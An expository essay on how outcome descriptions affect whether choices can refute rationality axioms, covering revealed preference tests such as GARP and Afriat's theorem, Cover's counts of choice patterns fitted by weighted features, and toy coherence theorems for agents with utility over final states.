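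Broome, discussing Maurice, calls this sharp practice, like stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him, and thinks rationality can't protect anyone from it. Filipović replies that the schemer has used neither force nor secret information. If money pumps are supposed to show why we should obey transitivity, then obeying it should protect us from these trades. The money-pump argument therefore works only for goods that people can exchange, described without reference to what else was on offer. When goods are described that way, Maurice's reasonable preferences are a counterexample to transitivity.

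Filipović proposes keeping the coarse description and giving up transitivity as a universal rule. Maurice could then take the first acceptable option he meets, which would never lead him around the cycle. The coarse description can still distinguish outcomes by a good's history, but not by the alternatives that were available. For example, a stolen $100 and a gift of $100 are different outcomes, because the agent ends up with one or the other whatever the alternatives were.

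### Asking the agent

James Dreier, in *Rational preference* (1996), also thinks that unlimited individuation threatens to make the axioms trivial, but he finds Broome's rule too strict. He asks how the agent itself distinguishes the options. An observer might invent a reason that makes Maurice's choices consistent, but if it isn't Maurice's reason, the apparent violation may be real. In a passage Mamou quotes, Dreier imagines asking Maurice whether he cares that home was the alternative to the mountains. If Maurice never noticed the cycle, or noticed it and didn't care, his preferences are irrational.

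Dreier's test uses preferences that no choice can reveal. In the trader's new ranking, "an apple when a cherry was on offer" has a utility of 4 and a banana has 2, so the trader must prefer that apple to a banana. Nobody can offer it this choice, because if the alternative is a banana, the apple is "an apple when a banana was on offer", which is a different outcome. But one could ask the trader to imagine the comparison. If it would rather have the banana, the ranking in the table is false and its preferences really do violate transitivity. In the same test, Maurice would have to imagine staying at home with no cowardice involved and compare that with mountaineering.

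The test therefore needs evidence beyond choices, so an observer with only a record of trades can't run it. Baccelli and Mongin prefer a rule based on the agent's actual preferences to Broome's rule, but they doubt that asking the agent will always work. The polite guest can explain the choice about the cake, but someone who has made the Allais choices may not understand a question about two kinds of zero, and the answer "I would have regretted it" doesn't establish which outcomes they were distinguishing. Dreier is not the first to ask for hypothetical comparisons, though, since Savage's theory already relies on preferences between acts that nobody could perform.

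Mamou describes a case where the test gives the wrong answer. Mauricette's preferences form the same cycle as Maurice's, but for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home. She loves Rome even more, but if she goes there when she could have stayed at home, she gets homesick. When asked to compare "home when Rome was on offer" with the mountains, she picks the mountains, so she fails the test that Maurice passes. Yet she seems no less reasonable than he is. The test divides home into two outcomes, when her reasons call for dividing Rome. Dreier could test every such comparison, as Mamou notes, but then an agent would have to check a great many imaginary choices before it could call itself consistent.

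Filipović worries that Herb will pass Dreier's test however many comparisons it includes. Herb really does feel better about Fiat when it appears beside Renault, and he can sincerely report whatever imaginary preferences the ranking requires. The test can't reject an odd preference that an agent actually has, though it can expose an invented excuse.

### Properties that motivate

Franz Dietrich and Christian List derive an agent's preferences from the properties of its options. On their account, only some properties motivate the agent, and its preference between two options depends on which of those each option has. Two options with the same motivating properties must then be equally good to the agent, even if they differ in other ways. A motivating property may concern the menu. For example, being the largest slice on the plate is such a property, and it can explain the polite guest's choice.

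This allows choices to depend on the menu without making them arbitrary. Suppose the guest wants as much cake as possible but will not take the largest slice on the plate. If we add an extra-large slice to the other three, there are 11 possible plates with two or more slices, and the same two motives determine the guest's choice from each. From the plate with all four slices, the guest should take the large one. A guest who likes moderation, and takes the middle slice or the smaller of the two middle ones, would take the medium slice from that plate but make the same choices as the first guest from the other ten. If we instead label every slice with the whole plate it came from, we can fit any choice from any plate, but earlier choices then imply nothing about the choice from a new plate.

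The objection is that "was beside a Volkswagen share" is also a property, and it may motivate Herb. With no limit on the properties, every menu can have its own property, and the claim is trivial again. The account also needs a way to find out what motivates an agent, which brings back Dreier's problem of evidence. The account gains content when the same short list of properties has to explain many choices, including new ones. Unlike Broome's rule, this requirement doesn't force anyone to decide whether politeness is a good reason.

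### Saving the axioms

Baccelli and Mongin raise a more technical objection, which would stand even if everyone agreed on when two outcomes count as the same. After a typical redescription, the axiom holds only because it no longer applies. Property α compares a menu with a smaller one inside it. Once every slice is labeled with its plate, no plate's options are among another's, so no choice could violate the property. The sure-thing principle compares two pairs of options that differ only in the prize shared within each pair. Relabeling one zero in the Allais choices creates another difference between the pairs, so the principle no longer applies to them. Baccelli and Mongin would prefer a restatement that implies the puzzling choices.

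They also find the Allais redescription incomplete. It adds regret for someone who takes B and draws ball 11, but leaves out the regret of someone who takes A and draws ball 5, missing 500 million. Theories of regret usually compare what the agent got with what the other option would have paid on the same ball. On ball 11, someone who chose B gets nothing but would have had 100 million with A, and someone who chose D gets nothing but would have had 100 million with C. The other comparisons match too, so an agent guided by this kind of regret chooses A and C, or B and D, but never Allais's pair, A and D. (The theory can produce his pair if each option has its own separate draw.) The redescription relied on the word "certain", but these ball-by-ball comparisons don't take certainty into account.

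Disappointment works better, because it compares a prize with the other prizes the same option might have paid. Suppose, for illustration, that any prize below the option's average payout loses 0.2 in utility. With u(100) = 10 and u(500) = 12 as before, A stays at 10 and B falls from 10.1 to 9.92, while C is worth about 0.92 and D 1.02. A now beats B and D beats C, which matches Allais's choices. But the penalty depends on what the other balls would have paid, so changing a common prize can reverse a preference, which the sure-thing principle forbids. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that the developed theories either keep the principle or reproduce the choices. Schwarz would count the disappointment as part of the outcome and keep maximizing expected utility. He thinks these special theories allow for too few kinds of goal to interest a philosopher much.

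Baccelli and Mongin's favorite repair concerns a paradox that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains one red ball and two others, each black or yellow. Many people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If the bets show what they find more likely, then they find red more likely than black, and black or yellow more likely than red or yellow. No probabilities fit both judgments, because adding yellow to both sides should not change which is more likely.

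The repair separates two sources of uncertainty, the colors in the urn and the ball that someone draws from it. Number the balls so that ball 1 is red and balls 2 and 3 may each be black or yellow, which gives four possible urns. Treat the urns as equally likely, and the balls in each urn too. The chance of winning with red is 1/3 in every urn, while the chance with black is 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 or 0. Both average 1/3. Now let the agent dislike variation between urns, by taking the square root of the chance in each urn before averaging:

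| Bet | Chance of winning in the four urns | Average of the square roots |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.58 |
| Black | 2/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 0.49 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 0.82 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1 | 0.80 |

Both of the usual choices follow from one formula, which could have failed to fit them. The agent uses expected utility for the draw from a known urn and when averaging over urns, but because it takes a square root between these steps, it doesn't maximize expected utility over the problem as a whole. The outcomes are still $100 or nothing.

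## What choices can refute once the features are fixed

Economists who study shopping decide in advance that the outcome of a purchase is a basket, a list of how much of each good the shopper takes home. Two baskets with the same quantities are the same outcome, regardless of what else was on the shelf or what day it was. Broome and Dreier looked for philosophical grounds for assumptions like this, but an economist can simply adopt one and see which purchases it rules out.

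The assumption alone rules out nothing, because a constant utility function still fits every record of purchases. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) therefore adds the condition that utility must be higher for a basket with more of one good and no less of any other. Two purchases can then refute the claim that a shopper maximizes utility.

### A shopper no utility function fits

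A shopper buys only rice and beans, in any fraction of a kilo. On Monday rice costs $2 a kilo and beans cost $1, and the shopper buys two kilos of rice. On Tuesday rice costs $1 and beans cost $2, and the shopper buys two kilos of beans. If we write each basket as (rice, beans), the costs are:

| Basket | Cost on Monday | Cost on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | $4, bought | $2 |
| (0, 2) | $2 | $4, bought |

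On Monday the shopper spent $4. Two kilos of beans cost $2, and the other $2 would have bought a kilo of rice, so the shopper could have afforded the basket (1, 2). If the shopper maximizes U, then U(2, 0) is at least U(1, 2). Because more is better, U(1, 2) is greater than U(0, 2), so U(2, 0) > U(0, 2). On Tuesday the shopper could have afforded (2, 1), and the same reasoning gives U(0, 2) > U(2, 0), so no function can satisfy both inequalities.

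### Afriat's theorem

To test a longer record, we number the purchases from 1 to T. At purchase t, the shopper buys basket xᵗ when the list of prices is pᵗ, so any basket x would have cost pᵗ·x. Basket xᵗ is revealed preferred to x if the shopper could have afforded x but bought xᵗ, which means pᵗ·xᵗ ≥ pᵗ·x. It is strictly revealed preferred if x was cheaper, which means pᵗ·xᵗ > pᵗ·x.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids any cycle of purchases in which each basket is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first. The rice and beans form the shortest possible cycle, but a cycle can include any number of purchases.

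Anyone who maximizes a utility function for which more is better satisfies GARP, because utility can't fall or stay level all the way along a chain and then be higher at the end than at the start. Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. For a finite record of purchases, he showed that these three statements are equivalent:

1. The record satisfies GARP.
2. There are numbers uᵗ and positive numbers λᵗ such that uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) for every pair of purchases s and t.
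3. Every purchase maximizes, among the baskets that cost no more, some utility function that is continuous, concave and strictly increasing.

"Strictly increasing" is the condition that more is better. "Concave" means roughly that each further helping of the same mixture adds no more utility than the one before. The number uᵗ is the utility of the basket bought at purchase t, and λᵗ is the value of an extra dollar at that point. With these numbers, one can write the function down directly:

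U(x) = the smallest, over all purchases t, of uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(x − xᵗ).

As an example of the construction, suppose the shopper buys the cheaper good each day, (0, 2) on Monday and (2, 0) on Tuesday. Each basket costs $2 when bought and would have cost $4 on the other day, so neither is revealed preferred to the other. Setting both u's to 2 and both λ's to 1 satisfies the inequalities, and the formula gives U(r, b) = min(2r + b, r + 2b) for r kilos of rice and b kilos of beans. A basket costs 2r + b on Monday, so no basket the shopper could buy for $2 has utility above 2, and (0, 2) has utility exactly 2. The same argument applies to Tuesday, when a basket costs r + 2b.

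With the original purchases, the inequalities would require Tuesday's u to be lower than Monday's by at least twice Monday's λ, and Monday's u to be lower than Tuesday's by at least twice Tuesday's λ. If both λ's are positive, each u would have to be lower than the other, which is impossible.

The theorem therefore implies that the claim "this shopper maximizes a utility function for which more is better" rules out exactly the records that violate GARP. It also implies that requiring the function to be concave and continuous rules out no further records, since any finite record that fits a function without those properties also fits one with them.

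Other restrictions exclude more. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example with two equally likely states, which we can treat as heads and tails on a fair coin. A ticket that pays $1 on heads costs $2, and a ticket that pays $1 on tails costs $1. Someone buys one heads ticket. A single purchase can't form a GARP cycle, so some increasing utility function fits it, such as one that values money on heads more than money on tails. But the same $2 would have bought two tails tickets, which together pay $2 with the same probability. If the utility function must also favor a larger prize at the same odds, no such function fits this purchase.

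### Near misses

A shopper who makes hundreds of sensible purchases and one careless one fails GARP, just as the buyer of rice and beans does. Afriat proposed an index to separate serious failures from slight ones. For a number e between 0 and 1, a basket counts as revealed preferred to another only if the other would have cost at most e times what the shopper spent. Lowering e discards the comparisons in which the shopper would have saved least. The index is the highest e at which the record contains no forbidden cycle (strictly, the least upper bound of such values).

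The index is 0.5 for the rice and beans because the other basket cost half as much on each day. If the other basket had cost $3.96 each time, the index would have been 0.99, and we might blame the failure on carelessness.

*The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) describes an experiment by Sippel in which subjects chose from ten budgets covering eight goods. Although 57 percent of the subjects violated GARP, few of the violations were severe by Afriat's index. Mattei tested undergraduates, graduate students and readers of a consumer magazine with 20 budgets each. Fewer than 4 percent of each group fell below an index of 0.95, the lowest Mattei accepted. A researcher who chose the threshold e after seeing the results could lower it until everyone passed, which would restore some of the freedom that fixing the outcomes removed.

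### A good that nobody recorded

The rice-and-beans shopper may also have bought wine. The utility function then has to cover three goods, but the record describes only two. Varian (1988), in *Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods*, showed that missing data like this removes almost every restriction that utility maximization places on the recorded choices.

Suppose we know that the shopper bought one bottle on Monday and two on Tuesday, but not the price of a bottle on either day. If a bottle cost $3 on Monday, Monday's shopping cost $4 + $3 = $7. Tuesday's shopping would have cost $2 + $6 = $8 at Monday's prices, so perhaps the shopper couldn't afford it. Monday's purchase then no longer reveals a preference over Tuesday's, and the cycle disappears. Any Monday price above $2 a bottle has the same effect.

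Varian's general argument sets the unknown price of the extra good, wine in this example, so high that differences in spending on it outweigh differences in all other spending. One purchase is then revealed preferred to another whenever it includes more wine, so no cycle can contain purchases with different amounts of wine. GARP still applies to purchases with the same amount of wine, because the wine adds the same cost to both baskets. If no two purchases include the same amount, no choice of rice and beans can refute maximization.

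If we know the price of wine but not the quantity, even that restriction disappears. For example, if wine cost $1 a bottle and the shopper bought one bottle on Monday and four on Tuesday, then Monday's shopping cost $5 and Tuesday's would have cost $6 on Monday, so again there is no cycle. Varian claimed that such quantities always exist, but van Bruggen (2016), in *A Comment on Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods*, found an error in the proof. Varian had chosen quantities that made each purchase revealed preferred to the one before it, but an earlier purchase could still be revealed preferred to a later one. In van Bruggen's counterexample, the second of three purchases cost 34, and the third would have cost 30 at the same prices, so each is revealed preferred to the other. The theorem is still true, because we can choose quantities that make every later basket too expensive at the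 time of every earlier purchase. Revealed preferences then run only from later purchases to earlier ones and can't form a cycle.

Some gap of this kind is unavoidable in real data. Varian mentions planned future consumption, which surely affects what people buy today but which researchers generally don't observe. The missing variable could also be something other than a good, such as the size of a household, which changes what the household wants.

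We can recover some content by limiting how much the missing good can matter. If the shopper bought one bottle on Monday and two on Tuesday, and we know Monday's wine cost no more than $2, the violation stands. Varian suggests measuring a violation by the smallest amount of spending on the missing good that would explain it away. If the explanation requires a shopper on a small income to have spent thousands of dollars on wine, we can reasonably reject it.

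Another way is to assume that the missing good doesn't affect how the shopper ranks the recorded ones, which economists call separability. Utility then has the form U(v(x), z), where x is the recorded basket, z is everything else, and v ranks recorded baskets the same way whatever z is. GARP applies to v, so the rice and beans choices violate it again. But a shopper who fails the test may still be maximizing a utility function that isn't separable, so Varian concludes that the usual tests are tests of separability rather than of maximization. In the previous section's terms, the economist's description of outcomes may have left out something the shopper cares about.

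*Revealed Price Preference* (Deb, Kitamura and colleagues, 2018) makes a different assumption, which suits records that cover only some goods. In its model, the shopper weighs the utility of the recorded goods against the disutility of spending money on them, since that money could have bought something else. The test then compares prices instead of baskets. Prices A are revealed preferred to prices B if the basket bought at B would have cost less at A, and these preferences must not form a cycle. The rice-and-beans shopper fails this test too, because Monday's basket would have been cheaper at Tuesday's prices and Tuesday's basket would have been cheaper at Monday's. This conclusion doesn't require knowing what else the shopper bought, provided that the other purchases mattered only through the money left for them.

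### When passing is easy

A shopper whose choices satisfy GARP may be maximizing utility, or may never have faced a choice that could show otherwise. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, observe that passing the test could be a triumph for economic theory or a sign that "almost anything goes." To distinguish these explanations, we need to know the test's power, the probability that it detects someone who isn't maximizing utility.

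Computing the power requires an assumption about what such a person would do. In the 1980s, Bronars proposed assuming that the person picks at random, with every basket that uses up the budget equally likely. If this shopper has $4 to spend on each of the two days, Monday's purchase contains between 0 and 2 kilos of rice. The shopper could have afforded it on Tuesday only if it contains at least 4/3 of a kilo of rice, which has probability 1/3. Likewise, Tuesday's purchase was affordable on Monday only if it contains at least 4/3 of a kilo of beans, also with probability 1/3. A violation requires both, so its probability is 1/9, and the random shopper passes eight times out of nine.

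If the shopper has $10 on Tuesday, the test has no power. Any basket that uses up $10 at Tuesday's prices would have cost at least $5 on Monday, when the shopper had $4. Since the shopper couldn't have afforded Tuesday's basket on Monday, we can't infer that they preferred Monday's basket to it, and no pair of purchases can form a cycle. The same problem arises in yearly data on household spending. Andreoni and colleagues cite a warning from Blundell, Browning and Crawford that incomes grow from year to year while relative prices change little, so a household can often afford last year's basket but could rarely have afforded this year's basket last year.

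More purchases at crossing budgets make the test much harder to pass by chance. If the random shopper has $4 on each of ten Mondays and ten Tuesdays, at the same prices as before, the choices violate GARP whenever at least one Monday basket has more than 4/3 of a kilo of rice and at least one Tuesday basket has more than 4/3 of a kilo of beans. The probability of this is (1 − (2/3)¹⁰)², or about 97 percent.

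Beatty and Crawford use a measure of success proposed by Reinhard Selten: the share of real records that pass a test minus the share of random records that would. If 95 percent of real shoppers pass, the measure is only 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06 for the two-day test but about 0.92 for the twenty-day test.

A test that detects random choices along a budget line might still miss more realistic alternatives, such as buying the same things out of habit. Andreoni and colleagues therefore estimate power by sampling from choices that subjects made in the experiment. They also measure how far the observed choices would have to shift before violations appeared. In an experiment on generosity, subjects divided money between themselves and a partner at various rates of exchange, and fewer than 10 percent violated GARP. Many of their choices were close to the points where budgets crossed, so Andreoni and colleagues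 consider the design efficient even though it revealed few violations. In a second experiment, on gambles, choices were more spread out, and choices over losses produced many more violations.

Results from unusual groups show how modest a standard GARP can be. Cox studied psychiatric hospital patients who could spend their tokens only at the hospital's store, and almost all of them satisfied the revealed preference axioms. When Harbaugh, Krause and Berry offered children chips and juice boxes, second graders did relatively poorly, but sixth graders did about as well as college students. Burghart, Glimcher and Lazzaro found that even very drunk subjects chose fairly consistently.

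### Three routes and a weighted sum

GARP relies on prices and budgets, which many choices lack. A common alternative is to describe each option by a few features and test whether the choices fit a single score, computed by multiplying each feature by a fixed tradeoff weight and adding the results. This hypothesis is much narrower than utility maximization, so choices can refute it without refuting utility maximization.

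Consider a driver who can take one of three routes, which we score from 0 to 10 for speed and for scenery. The highway gets (10, 0), a back road gets (4, 4) and the coast road gets (0, 10). The driver takes the back road. With weights a for speed and b for scenery, neither of them negative, the scores are:

| Route | Weighted sum | Product of the features |
|---|---|---|
| Highway (10, 0) | 10a | 0 |
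| Back road (4, 4) | 4a + 4b | 16 |
| Coast road (0, 10) | 10b | 0 |

The highway's and coast road's scores average 5a + 5b, so at least one of them is that high or higher. That score beats the back road's 4a + 4b unless both weights are zero, so no other nonnegative weights put the back road first. Yet the driver may well be a scalar maximizer, an agent whose choices maximize a single number. That number could be the product of the two features or the smaller of the two, either of which would suit someone who can't stand a route that is terrible in some respect.

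The choice, which no fixed weights fit, therefore refutes the claim that speed and scenery, measured on these scales, contribute separately and in fixed proportion to how good a route is. It doesn't refute scalar maximization. Whether fixed weights fit also depends on the scales. If we take the square root of each feature before adding, the highway and the coast road each score about 3.2 and the back road scores 4, so equal weights now put the back road first.

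Negative weights would also fit the choice, because a driver who dislikes speed and scenery equally prefers the route with the lowest total. Adding a fourth route that scores (0, 0) rules this out, because such a driver would take that one instead. Cover (1967) gives the general reason in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*. If we plot the options on a graph, a point inside the triangle formed by three others can't come first or last under any weights, positive or negative. The back road is inside the triangle formed by the other three routes.

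An observer who wants to keep the weights can add a feature called "balanced", which is 1 for the back road and 0 for the other routes. With weights of 1, 1 and 3, the back road scores 4 + 4 + 3 = 11, and the highway and the coast road each score 10. The weighted sum fits the choice again, but only because the observer added a feature to match it. If "balanced" is just a label for this one road, it implies nothing about any other road.

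A more useful definition of "balanced" covers every route. Let it be the smaller of the two original scores, so that it equals 4 for the back road and 0 for the others. With a weight of 1 on each feature, the back road scores 12 and beats the other two at 10. But these weights also give a new route at (9, 3) a score of 15, so the driver should prefer it to the back road. If the driver doesn't, we must raise the weight on balance or give up the three features, and enough choices may rule out every set of weights.

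### How much weights exclude

Cover's 1967 paper describes an art judge who scores each painting on d attributes and ranks the paintings by a weighted sum. There are 24 ways to rank four paintings without ties. With two attributes, the weighted sum can produce only 12 of them, even if weights can be negative. With three attributes, it can produce all 24, so the model doesn't restrict the judge's ranking. For ten paintings and three attributes, Cover's formula gives only 1,742 possible rankings out of 3,628,800, which is a severe restriction.

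A related formula gives the count for separate choices between two options. Cover (1964) proved it in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, a report on machines that sort patterns into two classes, and published the result in a journal paper in 1965. Earlier proofs go back to the mathematician Ludwig Schläfli.

An agent with a given list of three weights picks option A if the weighted sum of the feature differences, A's minus B's, is positive, and option B if it is negative. Each possible list of weights is a point in three-dimensional space. For each choice, the lists that make A and B tie form a plane through the origin, and we can infer from the agent's choice which side of the plane its weights are on. Ten choices give ten planes, which cut the space into regions. All the weights in one region produce the same ten choices, and weights in different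 regions differ on at least one, so the number of choice patterns that some weights fit equals the number of regions.

One plane makes two regions. A new plane splits in two every region it passes through. If there are already m planes, they cross the new one in m lines through the origin, and those lines divide it into 2m pieces, one for each region it passes through. So each new plane adds 2m regions, and the total grows as 2, 4, 8, 14, 22, 32, 44, 58, 74, 92. The tenth number is the answer for ten choices. For m choices and d features, the general formula is

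number of patterns = 2 × Σ C(m − 1, k), summing over k from 0 to d − 1,

where C(m − 1, k) is the number of ways to pick k things from m − 1. The total number of patterns, fitted or not, is 2ᵐ. A few values show how quickly the balance changes:

| Features | Patterns of ten choices that fit | Patterns of twenty choices that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 1,024 | 2 of 1,048,576 |
| 3 | 92 (9%) | 382 (0.04%) |
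| 5 | 512 (50%) | 10,072 (1%) |
| 10 | 1,024 (100%) | 524,288 (50%) |

If ten choices fit a model with ten weights, we have learned nothing, because any pattern of choices would have fitted. When three weights are enough to fit twenty choices, the chance that choices made by coin toss would also have fitted is about one in 2,700. With twice as many choices as weights, half of the possible patterns fit, and Cover proposes two choices per weight as the natural capacity of a machine that decides by weighting features.

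The formula assumes that the feature differences are in general position, meaning that no d of them are linearly dependent. Real features often break this condition, for instance when they take only the values 0 and 1, so that the same differences recur. Fewer patterns then fit, and the formula gives an upper limit. Requiring positive weights further reduces the number of patterns that fit.

Repeating the same options in different pairs also breaks the condition. Five options make ten pairs, which gives 1,024 possible patterns of choice. Choices that follow a fixed ranking without ties maximize some scalar utility function, and five options have 120 such rankings, so scalar maximization allows 120 of the patterns. Three weights allow at most 72. Most of the exclusion therefore comes from treating an option as the same outcome in every pair, and the weights add comparatively little. If the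 ten pairs involve twenty different options, each of the 1,024 patterns fits some utility function, and any content has to come from the weights.

### When stable weights are informative

Cover's count applies only if someone has named the features before seeing the choices. Otherwise, a single feature can fit any choices, because it can be defined as 1 for whichever option the agent picked and 0 for the rest. Searching through a long list of plausible features has a similar effect. An observer can choose 1,140 sets of three from 20 candidate features. If each set fits 92 of the 1,024 patterns of ten choices, about 100 sets on average will fit a pattern produced by coin tosses. The table's count is for three features fixed in advance, so it doesn't apply when an observer searches the sets and reports only the best one.

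Whether the weights predict anything new also depends on having far fewer features than choices. Of the 92 patterns of ten choices that three weights can fit, 72 determine what the agent should do in an eleventh choice. The other 20 don't, because some of the weights that fit the first ten choices favor one option and some favor the other. With ten features, 1,022 of the 1,024 patterns don't determine the eleventh choice. Cover reached the same conclusion about pattern-sorting machines, which need many examples before they can classify a new one unambiguously.

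Even a hundred choices may tell us little if they fit any positive weights. Suppose that one route in every pair is both faster and more scenic, and the driver always takes it. We learn that the driver likes speed and scenery, but nothing about the tradeoff between them. To learn that, we need pairs in which the features conflict, at various rates of exchange. If the driver takes (6, 2) over (3, 7), three points of speed are worth more than five of scenery. If the driver also takes (3, 7) over (5, 2), two points of speed are worth less than five of scenery. The weight on speed must be between 5/3 and 5/2 times the weight on scenery, and further choices could contradict this.

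Perfect agreement is too much to expect from most agents, so an observer may want to allow a few mistakes. More patterns then fit than the table shows, and Cover's report left the calculation of how many more to later work. The observer can fix the tolerance in advance, run the same fitting procedure on random choices, and see how often those choices pass. This is equivalent to computing the power of a GARP test.

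The remaining condition is that the weights should be the same in separate sets of choices, such as the driver's trips to work and on holiday. Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling all of them changes no choice. With three features and five choices in each set, 22 of the 32 possible patterns in each set can be matched by some weights. Across both sets, 484 (22 × 22) of the 1,024 combined patterns fit if each set can have its own weights, but at most 92 fit if both sets must share the same weights. Finding that weights fitted to one set also predict the other is therefore much stronger evidence than finding good weights for each set separately. The same arithmetic applies when a language model makes the choices.

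A driver whose weights differ between work and holidays may still be maximizing one number, since scenery, for example, might matter more on holiday. We can express this by treating "scenery on a working day" and "scenery on holiday" as separate features and splitting the other two the same way, which gives six features instead of three. The claim is then the weaker one that allows 484 patterns, and a serious test of it would need more choices from both working days and holidays.

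## Utility that depends only on later outcomes

The driver's features described whole routes, including the scenery. A traveler who cares only about where the trip ends and how much money remains would ignore the scenery. For agents that plan ahead, the most important restriction on utility may be that it can depend only on how things end up, not on the actions that led there.

### Paying in both directions

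An agent starts at B or C and can go from either one to X or Y, where the trip ends. The roads from B to X and from C to Y each cost a cent, and the other two are free. The agent takes the road that costs a cent from either start.

Let U(place, money) be the agent's utility for ending at a place with a given change in its money, in cents. If the agent maximizes U, its two choices imply

U(X, −1) ≥ U(Y, 0) and U(Y, −1) ≥ U(X, 0).

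If it also likes money, then U(X, 0) > U(X, −1) and U(Y, 0) > U(Y, −1). Together these give

U(X, 0) > U(X, −1) ≥ U(Y, 0) > U(Y, −1) ≥ U(X, 0),

which is impossible, so no utility function over final place and money fits an agent that likes money and makes these choices. Without the assumption about money, a function that gives 1 for having lost a cent and 0 otherwise would fit. To check the assumption, we could offer the agent a free cent at X and at Y.

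The agent wastes money even though nobody is trying to exploit it. If a coin toss decides where the agent starts, it ends up at X half the time and at Y the other half, and it always pays a cent. If it reversed both choices, it would end up at each place just as often and never pay.

A utility function over histories fits the agent if it assigns 1 to "B, then X" and "C, then Y", and 0 to the other two trips. This is the indicator construction again, but here it might describe a real preference, since the two toll roads may be prettier.

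### The toy coherence theorem

Coherence arguments are meant to show that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must act as if it maximizes expected utility. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) gives a small example of how such an argument can have content when utility depends only on the final state.

In this setting, time runs in steps up to a final time T. At each step, the agent sees the current state of the world and takes an action, which may depend on the state and the time. The state and the action fully determine the next state. Only the state at time T has any value.

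If every final state has the same value, every policy is optimal. By the theorem, some policies are optimal only in this trivial case, namely those whose choices force all the final states to have the same value.

For example, suppose a house has a hall, a kitchen and a bedroom, and an agent can get from any room to any other in one step. The agent's policy is to stay where it is. Staying in a room is optimal only if that room is worth at least as much as each of the others. So if staying is optimal in every room, all three rooms have the same value.

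The general proof works backward from the end. Let V[s, T] be the value of final state s. For earlier times, let

V[s, t] = the largest V[s′, t + 1] among the states s′ that the agent can reach from s in one step.

V[s] is the best final value still available from state s at time t. A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a state with the highest V. Suppose the agent can move to either P or Q from two different states, and it moves to P from one and to Q from the other. If the policy is optimal, the first choice requires V[P] ≥ V[Q] and the second requires V[Q] ≥ V[P], so the two values are equal. The final state that the policy reaches from P must then have the same value as the one it reaches from Q.

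Such ties can form chains, and a cycle of preferences also forces the states in it to tie. If the ties connect all the final states, only the trivial utility function remains, which gives every final state the same value. Otherwise, the final states fall into separate groups, and the agent's preferences between groups contain no cycle. We can then number the groups from worst to best, and the policy is optimal when those numbers are the utilities.

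If all the roads from B and C were free, an agent might go from B to X and from C to Y because it values X and Y equally. The one-cent toll rules out this explanation for an agent that likes money, because an indifferent agent would take the free road.

### How much the theorem excludes

If the agent in the house has one move left, it has 27 possible policies, since it can choose any of three rooms from each of three rooms. The theorem excludes only the six policies whose choices lead to three different rooms, including the policy of staying put. A policy that never leads to the bedroom is optimal if we assign the bedroom a value of 0 and the other rooms a value of 1.

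Ten rooms allow ten billion policies, and the theorem excludes about 0.04 percent of them. But if we require a strictly best choice from every room, the agent must always go to the same room. Only three of the 27 policies for three rooms do this, and only ten of the ten billion for ten rooms. Restricting utility to final states therefore excludes little in this kind of world unless we also restrict ties.

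Wentworth and Lorell note that the theorem extends to agents that are only approximately optimal, whose inconsistent choices between two final states show that they value those states nearly equally. An agent that pays the toll in both directions could be indifferent between X and Y and careless about single cents. A toll of $1,000 would make this explanation harder to believe.

They think the theorem's main limitation is that it leaves out uncertainty. Random changes in the state would be easy to add, but the proof fails if the agent can't see the current state. Such an agent might want to leave itself a note, for example, so an action could be valuable for what it lets the agent know later.

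### Rewards before the end

The theorem also fails if the agent can get rewards before time T. Suppose the agent in the house gets 1 for each step in which it stays put, and the final room adds 0.5 if it is the kitchen and nothing otherwise. Staying put is now optimal even though the final rooms have different values, because moving to the kitchen gives up at least 1 to gain 0.5. We can make any policy optimal in the same way, by rewarding each of its actions enough to outweigh everything that comes later. Wentworth and Lorell therefore call the assumption of zero earlier rewards "load-bearing".

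The paper compares this to electric fields. The right arrangement of charges can produce any field, so no field can violate the theory. But where there are no charges, a field must satisfy a stricter equation. Rewards play the role of charges, and an agent's choices must be consistent with one another during any stretch of time without rewards. If they aren't, the agent may still maximize some utility function, but that function must depend heavily on what happens during that stretch.

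### Consistent estimates of value

An agent can store an estimate of how good each state is at each time and move to the state with the highest estimate, rather than recalculate every possible future before each choice. In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, Wentworth asks when such estimates are consistent.

His example is a game in which a player holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. Only the final number counts. Each turn, the player chooses one of four operations:

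- double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone
- add 2
- subtract 1
- halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1.

An operation that would take the number outside the range does nothing. From 23, the player can reach 23, 25, 22 or 70, so the estimates must satisfy

V(23, turn 5) = the largest of V(23), V(25), V(22) and V(70) on turn 6.

This is a Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. Suppose the stored estimates for turn 6 are 31, 36, 28 and 33, but the estimate for 23 on turn 5 is 40. These estimates are inconsistent, because the player can't do better than 36. We can tell this without knowing which final numbers score well, because the goal sets only the values at the end, and the same equations apply to earlier turns whatever the goal is.

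Earlier rewards would again remove the restriction. If holding 23 on turn 5 were worth 4 in itself, the estimate of 40 would be correct. In general, we can make any estimates consistent by setting the reward for moving from s to s′ at time t to

V(s, t) − V(s′, t + 1).

Every action then yields a total of V(s, t), counting the estimated value of what follows. (A comment on the post derives this formula but has the sign reversed.)

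Wentworth concludes that an agent acting on inconsistent estimates does not maximize any utility function over final states. This is too strong as a claim about behavior. Adding 10 to every estimate for turn 6 violates the equations but keeps the options in the same order, so the player makes the same choices. To show that an agent's behavior is inconsistent, we need to look at its choices.

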